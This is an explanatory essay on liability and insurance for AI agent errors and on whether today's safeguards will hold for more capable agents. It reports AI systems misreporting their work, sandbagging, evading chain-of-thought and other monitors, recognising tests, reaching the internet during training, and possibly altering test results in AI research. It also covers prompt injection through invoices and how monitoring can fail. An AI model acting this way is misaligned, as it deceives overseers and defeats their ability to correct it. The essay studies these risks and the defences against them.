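Suppose the traveller asks for the second week of May 2027 and the agent books 17 to 23 May, at least a week too late however the weeks are counted. The flight and hotel cost $1,140 and are non-refundable.

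The airline and the hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Under American law, the contracts probably bind the traveller even though a program made them. She can ask for a refund or dispute the card payment, but she has no good claim that either company did something wrong unless its website was misleading.

Her best claim is against the travel company, because it promised her a service and operated the agent that failed. The company cannot defend itself by blaming the software. Rivers rejected that kind of argument from Air Canada, AB 316 rules it out in California, and the CMA would treat the agent's mistake like an employee's. A British customer could also complain that the service did not do what the company said it would.

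The travel company still has other defences. Its software showed her the itinerary before payment, and she clicked the button to confirm it. A court might decide that she should have noticed the dates, and reduce or refuse her compensation. If the company had let the agent book without her approval, it would not have this defence. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep the button even if few customers read the screen.

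Her request might also have been unclear. May 2027 begins on a Saturday, so the "second week" could mean 3 to 9 May or 10 to 16 May. If she wanted the later dates and the agent booked the earlier ones, the travel company could reasonably argue that the agent had followed her instructions, and she could reasonably answer that a human travel agent would have asked which dates she meant.

She may also have to prove what she typed. Moffatt had a screenshot, but the traveller may have closed the window without taking one, and the travel company holds the log. In the Canadian case, Air Canada disputed Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare without producing any evidence, so Rivers assumed that its evidence would not have helped it. Another judge might draw the same conclusion if the travel company refuses to show its log. A company that never kept a log, and can explain why, would be safer, at least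 until a law requires one.

Legal costs could keep her from pursuing the claim at all. A lawyer could easily charge more than $1,140, so she would probably have to represent herself in a small-claims process, as Moffatt did.

The traveller would find it much harder to recover the money from the AI company, because they have no contract with it. In many legal systems, a person usually can't recover a purely financial loss by suing a stranger for negligence, and the EU's directive excludes such losses too. The travel company has a contract with the AI company, but under terms like those Dickinson Wright describes, the travel company has accepted sole responsibility for the mistake. If a model update caused the same error for 300 customers, the travel company could owe them $342,000 and have nobody to pass the cost to.

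Because her passport number was stolen, she might also have a claim under European and British data protection law. People can seek compensation for misuse of their personal data from the company in charge of it and from companies that process it on that company's behalf. If the AI company had broken its own duties, for example by failing to secure the data it received, she could claim against it directly. But she would first have to show that the loan in her name began with a message from her travel agent's software, and she may not know the message exists.

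## Does liability for everyday failures make agents safer?

If customers like the Lisbon traveller rarely win compensation, companies also have less reason to prevent the mistakes. For Kolt, the purposes of liability are to compensate the people an agent harms and to make the companies that build and run agents more careful. A company that cares only about money buys a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than the compensation it is expected to prevent.

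### When a safeguard pays for itself

In a hypothetical example, a travel company's agent completes one million tasks a year, and one in 10,000 ends in an error that costs the customer $800. The 100 errors cause $80,000 of harm. The company could prevent all of them by spending $50,000 a year on software that checks each booking against the customer's request. The software is worth buying for society as a whole. But if only a fifth of the affected customers claim compensation, the company pays out $16,000, so it doesn't buy the software.

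The company would save money only if customers claimed for more than 62.5% of the errors. Many will not, because they never notice the error, cannot prove what they typed or don't think $800 is worth the trouble. A court could make up for the missing claims by awarding each successful customer five times her loss, but ordinary compensation covers only the loss itself.

The result changes if the safeguard is cheaper or the company is larger. A spending limit that cost $10,000 and prevented the same errors would pay for itself immediately. At ten million tasks a year, the company would expect to pay $160,000, while the checking software might cost little more than before. Liability for everyday failures can therefore plausibly make limits and approval steps worth their cost, especially at large companies.

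Liability gives companies a less certain incentive to keep logs. Logs help a company find the cause of an error and resist false claims, but they also give customers evidence. If better logs raised the share of customers who claim from a fifth to a half, the company's payments would rise from $16,000 to $40,000.

A company that makes an error can lose customers as well as having to pay compensation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that liability matters less for accidents that harm a company's customers than for those that harm strangers, because competition and reputation already encourage companies to take care with customers. Railway made deletions reversible after PocketOS complained in public, without a court order. Hugging Face had no such influence as a customer over OpenAI's tests. Trout also notes that companies take less care when buyers cannot see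 how safe a product is. Few developers publish safety results for their agents, so liability probably still helps protect customers.

### A loss larger than the company

Suppose the same company also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year, or 125 times the harm from wrong bookings. But if the company is worth $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. A $2 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected loss by only $50,000. The company would decline it even if every victim could sue and win.

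Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. The law professor Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. If the damages would bankrupt the company anyway, it has no financial reason to make the disaster less severe.

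The largest developers have far more money than the company in the example. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's IPO prospectus. That would cover a $100 billion loss, but not one many times larger.

Small companies reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner, and even ordinary errors can exceed it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that early-stage companies with limited funds provide many AI legal services, and that providers often limit their liability by contract. A start-up with $100,000 could not repay the 300 travellers who lost $342,000 in total.

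The calculation leaves out motives other than money. Executives presumably do not want to cause a disaster, and they may fear bankruptcy more than the figures imply. Trout accepts that the wish to survive can make companies more careful, but lists overconfident founders and a race for customers among the pressures that make them less careful.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

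One remedy is to require insurance, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay. The company would pay a yearly premium based on the expected loss, even if the disaster never happened. If safeguards lowered the premium, it would have a reason to buy them. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, combined with strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness.

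Weil's other remedy is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add a sum for the larger disaster the developer had risked. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened.

The table shows both remedies applied to the invented company, assuming that insurers charge exactly the expected loss and that courts can estimate the risk correctly.

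| Rule | What the company expects to pay each year for a risk with $10 million of expected harm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for $50 million | $105,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion | $10 million |
| Punitive damages, with a near miss every 20 years on average | About $10 million |
| Punitive damages, with a near miss every 200 years on average | About $5.1 million |

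Ordinary liability leaves $9.9 million of the yearly expected harm unpaid. If a near miss happens once in 20 years, an award of $198 million would cover that amount, and the company can afford it. If one happens once in 200 years, the award would have to be nearly $2 billion, twice what the company is worth. Weil accepts this limit. His scheme deters only large incidents that come with smaller, more likely ones, so it would do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by a system that had behaved well until then.

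A company might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and would apply punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

That test would be hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have closed the agents' route to the internet, or it could have stopped rewarding successful cheating during training, which might also have reduced the wider danger. A jury would have to decide which measure was more cost-effective and estimate the cost of a disaster that had not happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) observes that Weil's scheme leaves such estimates to courts and juries. This is probably the scheme's greatest practical weakness.

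The same paper proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, with companies paying in advance according to their risk. Governments already play a similar role in insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents. The paper concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival. Charges that rose with the risk could still encourage companies to be careful, but only if somebody could measure the risk.

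Weil describes his remedies as controversial and says that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the political prospects of his proposals. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung take the risk seriously but give liability a smaller role, mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability addresses the central problem directly.

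Heavier liability can also have bad side effects. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that it can lead to excessive caution when a technology's effects are uncertain. According to Kolt, if courts expected more care from specialised agents than from general ones, developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents. Companies with less money might then build less reliable versions, and they would be less able to pay for the harm.

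### What insurers will cover

No insurer sells full cover for the hypothetical catastrophe. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Smaller losses can also exceed a company's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

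A requirement to hold $50 million of cover would therefore barely affect the billion-dollar company. It would matter much more to the travel start-up with $100,000, whose customers would then have a chance of being repaid.

Whether insurance also makes companies safer depends on what insurers ask before they sell it. Insurance on its own reduces a company's reason to take care, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making the company pay part of each loss, charging it less if it has good safeguards, monitoring it, and refusing claims when it breaks the policy's terms.

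Most insurers probably do not yet reward customers for taking precautions with AI. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. An insurer that has not asked about a customer's agent cannot reward the customer for limiting what the agent may spend.

Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude different combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" caused by generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, but they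 have so far made limited use of them. Verisk, which publishes the standard clauses, is considering more for agents. The broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI. An exclusion restores a company's reason to be careful, but it may leave victims with nobody who can pay.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies without adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficult cases involve agents that cause losses using access their owners gave them, because cyber policies are usually written for break-ins or other security events. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. They worry that one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once, which would undermine their usual practice of spreading risk across customers who have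 accidents at different times.

A few specialist insurers already work more like inspectors. Before covering a company, Armilla tests its models for weaknesses and checks how it manages risk, and it refuses uses such as medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to offer small American businesses a policy from January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. To settle a claim under such a policy, someone must establish what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone approved its action. An insurer would therefore have a commercial reason to ask for mandates and logs, including logs that a customer might prefer not to keep.

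### Evidence from older industries

Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies unable to pay for harm take less care to prevent it. He cites Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. The evidence on product safety is mixed, and greater liability sometimes made little or no difference.

Insurers' record is mixed too. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. In other industries, insurers have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research, and he includes these failures in his argument.

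Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce rare, large accidents that harm strangers. He therefore recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, preferably from a specialised insurer that AI developers own jointly. Each developer would have a reason to check the others because it would share their losses. He would bar developers from using an insurer that they own alone, since the money at risk would still be their own.

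None of this research measures whether liability makes AI agents safer. A useful study would count errors per million tasks before and after a change in the law, at companies the change affected and at companies it did not. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously could be studied this way, but companies may run the same software in every state, which would leave no comparison group. Insurers could compare claims per task for customers whose agents need approval and customers whose agents do not, if they knew how many tasks each agent performed.

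Catastrophes are too rare to study by counting them, so researchers would have to study near misses, and companies are the main source of information about those. Liability may make companies less willing to share it. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny executives coverage when they are sued personally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage written reports. Large punitive damages for near misses would discourage written reports too, so Weil's scheme would probably need a separate duty to report near misses.

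## Would safeguards built for today's agents work on more capable ones?

A duty to report near misses would show where safeguards fail, but only for the agents that companies run today. Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that building infrastructure for agents now can prepare society for more advanced ones. That depends on what properties an agent must have for each safeguard to work.

The dental practice's bookkeeping agent can fail in four ways. It may err, as it did when the practice overpaid the laboratory by $3,600. An outsider may manipulate it with an invoice that contains hidden instructions to pay a different account. An employee may misuse it by telling it to pay a company he secretly owns. Or the agent may be capable and misaligned. If its training rewarded it whenever a customer's accounts balanced at the end of the month, it might shift money between suppliers to make the accounts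 balance and report that it had paid everyone correctly. This last case is invented, but OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes rewarded successful cheating.

### What each safeguard depends on

An identifier works if the agent's operator wants others to recognise the agent, or if someone else can require the identifier. The practice's bank could refuse payment requests without one, so even a misaligned agent would need an identifier to pay the laboratory. Each identity should also belong to only one agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can run many copies of a model at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can guarantee a unique identity.

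A log is useful if the agent cannot alter it and somebody reads it. The bank's record of payments meets the first condition, but the agent's summary of its work does not, because the model writes it.

A fixed rule, such as a cap on payments, applies in the same way to every agent, however capable. Real-time monitoring depends on harmful actions looking different from ordinary ones. If the monitor is another AI model, it also has to keep up as the agents it watches become more capable.

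Approval depends on a person having time to review the agent's request and being able to check it against something the agent did not produce. Rollback requires someone to notice the harm while it can still be undone. Payment checks work if the agent pays through a participating network and the harm shows up as a wrong amount or recipient.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | The agent errs | An outsider manipulates it | Its user misuses it | It is capable and misaligned |
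|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Somebody insists on it | Helps afterwards: leads to the deployer | Helps afterwards: leads to the deployer, not the attacker | Weak: the user can leave it off or borrow a name | Works only where others refuse unmarked agents |
| Activity log | The agent can't change it and somebody reads it | Strong: shows the misread figure | Strong: contains the planted text | Strong if the deployer holds it, weak if the user does | Good for actions, doubtful for reasons |
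| Real-time monitoring | Harm looks unusual | Partial: catches the errors somebody expected | Partial: a new account number may be genuine | Weak: the payment may look ordinary | Doubtful: the agent may know what the monitor looks for |
| Human approval | Time and independent facts | Strong if the invoice is beside the payment | Partial: a forged invoice may fool the manager too | None if the dishonest user gives the approval | Weak if she sees only what the agent shows her |
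| Rollback | Early notice of a reversible action | Strong inside one company's systems | Partial: thieves move money quickly | Partial, for the same reason | Weak against leaks and slow harm |
| Payment checks | A participating network and a precise limit | Partial: limits the size of the error | Strong against an unlisted recipient, weak against a bad deal | Weak if the user sets the limits | Limits spending but nothing else |

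The safeguards in the misuse column are already weak, and greater capability would make that weakness more harmful. Those in the first two columns could improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at release in September, resists prompt injection much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. The dispute over whether safeguards will transfer to more capable agents mostly concerns the last column.

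### The case for starting now

Identifiers take years to become useful because banks, websites and other agents must first be able to recognise them. The proposal for signing agents' web requests is still a draft, and the EU's logging duties won't apply before December 2027. If governments waited for a dangerous agent to appear, they would have nothing in place to identify it. Oversight layers and rollback don't have this problem, and Chan and colleagues add that some tools can wait until agents are able to use them. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for identifiers, certificates and laws, which need many participants.

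Another argument is that outside checks don't depend on the agent's goodwill. Chan and colleagues compare training a model to behave well with training drivers, and building infrastructure around it with installing traffic lights and roundabouts. A roundabout slows reckless drivers as well as careful ones. Most of their proposals would also work with any kind of AI inside the agent, so a new type of model would not make them obsolete.

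OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company also warns against relying on such barriers alone.

That warning points to the main weakness in the comparison with roads. Unlike a roundabout, the barriers around an agent are made of software, and capable agents are good at finding flaws in software. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A payment cap that no bookkeeping agent could get around today is only as secure as the bank's computers. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack its barriers so that it can find such flaws first. This seems sensible, but it can only test the barriers against models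 that already exist.

Early use also exposes flaws while they are still easy to fix. Railway made deletions reversible after one customer lost a database for about a day. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet during training in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

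OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have caught the July attack more than a day early. The September case is better evidence, because the monitoring's designers had already studied the July attack. Both accounts come from OpenAI, though, and the agents in July had made little effort to deceive human reviewers. A quick alert about an agent that isn't hiding from staff doesn't show how well the system would detect one that is.

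Practices from ordinary commerce may carry over too, such as payment networks' mandates that spell out what an agent may do. In the British AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out a full attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that such attacks fell substantially when the testers told the model that anything not listed was out of bounds. Vague instructions seem to cause some of the dangerous behaviour, as they did with the scam websites. But the instruction worked only because the model followed it, so we can infer little from this result about an agent that would not.

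### Reading a model's reasoning

The evidence that most worries safety researchers concerns a different kind of check, monitoring a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Another program can read this text and alert staff to anything suspicious. For example, a transfer between two suppliers may look like ordinary bookkeeping, but reasoning about making the accounts appear to balance would reveal that it is not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading this text can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

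Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only if the text contains the relevant information, and nothing guarantees that. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, called the method promising but possibly fragile. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect the method.

One safety test tells a model to control what it writes in its reasoning, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its intermediate steps. Success is a bad sign, because a model that can control this text might be able to disguise it. In March 2026, models mostly failed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time, which OpenAI found encouraging. By September, according to Financial Express, the success rate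 was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March figure is not comparable with these because that test used longer reasoning, which is harder to control. The three later figures are for the same length of reasoning, and they rise steeply.

OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

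Astra behaved better than its predecessor on other measures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, Astra could have received fewer for the same behaviour because its reasoning reveals less. Astra may well be better aligned, but reading its reasoning has become a weaker way to confirm this.

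### Can developers reverse the decline?

Whether written reasoning stays useful depends on why it became harder to monitor. Part of the cause may be Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work happens without any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. According to TNW (2026), Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". TNW also notes that people on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 paper together.

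Design is only one factor in the decline. A later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, as described by Inc. Russia, also attributes it to growing ability, training methods and efforts to save computing power. According to the study, a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Companies can therefore sometimes get readable reasoning by paying more, but they have commercial reasons not to.

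If growing ability is the main cause, paying more will not help for long. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer do the job companies now give it. OpenAI's report on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, gives this view some support. The blogger thezvi quotes the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It found the model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. But the study that Inc. Russia describes found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Such control is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model deceives anyone.

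OpenAI has also found failings that would matter to an ordinary customer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The dental practice's manager relies on both when she approves a batch of payments. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

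Companies usually respond to an imperfect check by adding others. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the model's written reasoning, they may all miss whatever it leaves out, and the combined failure rate could be as high as one in ten. OpenAI's current system therefore includes probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity, according to Business Today. These don't depend on what the model writes, although that doesn't establish how reliable they are.

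### Where the safeguards would not reach

People who run freely available models on their own computers can leave out identifiers, logs and requests for approval. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that poor reliability and oversight may put off legitimate users more than determined criminals. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem for companies. A company can control every agent in its own office and agree on rules with its partners, but on the open internet its agents meet others that no common authority governs. Freely available models are improving too, so unless something closes this gap, the agents operating without these safeguards will become more capable each year.

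Another gap is inside the AI companies, which use their most capable models before anyone else does. A bank or a shop can refuse an agent that behaves oddly, but no outsider is there to do this when an agent helps its own developer with research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in its capability for improving AI systems, the first model it has released with that rating. The company's analysis, as thezvi quotes it, describes how a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but if it passed both automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models.

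None of the payment networks' checks would apply there, and an identifier would add little because everyone already knows whose agent it is. Logs, monitoring and approval could help, but the company would be checking itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models, which would at least give an outside body something to inspect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested the allegation.

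A simpler problem with human review is volume. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check about 420 in a seven-hour day. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would need 24 reviewers, which would wipe out most of the savings from using agents. Software could pass on only the most suspicious 1%, which one person could review in under two hours. Safety would then depend on whether the software had missed anything in the other 9,900. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a leading proposal for asking a person's consent each time cannot keep pace with autonomous agents. They cite an analysis that found 144 software identities for every human one in company systems.

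Greater capability makes this worse because agents work faster and each piece of work takes longer for people to understand. A manager can compare two invoice totals in seconds, but checking an agent's five-year plan for the practice might take her longer than writing one. An approval step that works well for payments may therefore become a formality as the tasks grow, without anyone deciding to remove it.

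The remaining objection applies even when every record is complete and honest. A credential proves who runs an agent and what it is allowed to do. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. In the invented bookkeeping case, every transfer could stay below the bank's cap and go to an approved supplier, so the log would show only permitted payments. An investigator could establish that the accounts were wrong, but she would struggle to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or had pursued a goal that nobody intended. The distinction matters because better instructions might fix a mistake, whereas a misaligned model might behave the same way at every other practice that uses it.

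These objections affect some safeguards more than others. Laws could narrow the gaps in coverage for private and internal use without any advance in technology. The problems of volume and intent are harder to solve because they get worse as agents improve. On present evidence, the safeguards most likely to carry over are limits enforced from outside the agent, such as payment caps, narrow permissions and delays before an action becomes final, provided the systems enforcing them are secure. Safeguards that rely on a person or program understanding the agent are the least certain to last, and they are also the ones that would reveal misalignment.

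### What would settle the dispute?

A direct experiment would keep the safeguards fixed and change the model. Researchers could build a simulated dental practice and run its bookkeeping agent on several generations of models, in some runs instructing the model to misdirect money and conceal it. They would measure the share of wrong payments each safeguard stopped, with and without access to the model's reasoning. If the bank's cap and the delay before payment stopped the same share for every generation, that would be good evidence that they carry over. If the share fell as models improved, success with today's agents would be weak evidence that the safeguards would work on later ones.

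Comparable measurements from several companies would help show why written reasoning is becoming less revealing. OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report results on the same tasks. If models with conventional designs also became harder to monitor as they improved, capability would be the likelier cause, and an industry standard on design could only slow the decline. If the decline occurred mainly in models like Astra, design would be the likelier cause, and developers could choose to stop it.

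Outsiders may soon provide evidence from inside OpenAI as well. In November the company signed agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke models to try, that models have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Strong evidence against the last claim would seriously weaken the case for relying on today's monitoring. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

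Records of real incidents would show how well safeguards work outside staged tests. For each incident, a company could publish how long it took to notice, which safeguard raised the alarm, and whether anyone could still undo the harm. The Medicare break-in took OpenAI about two months to find, and the September case took 15 minutes. If detection stayed as quick as in the September case over several generations of more capable models, the case that today's safeguards will work on later agents would be much stronger. An incident would count heavily against it if every permission was valid, no monitor raised an alarm, and the victim discovered the harm.

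A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result may show only how it behaves in tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, according to thezvi. The simulated dental practice would have the same problem, so researchers would have to make it hard to tell from a real one or give more weight to how agents behave in real work.
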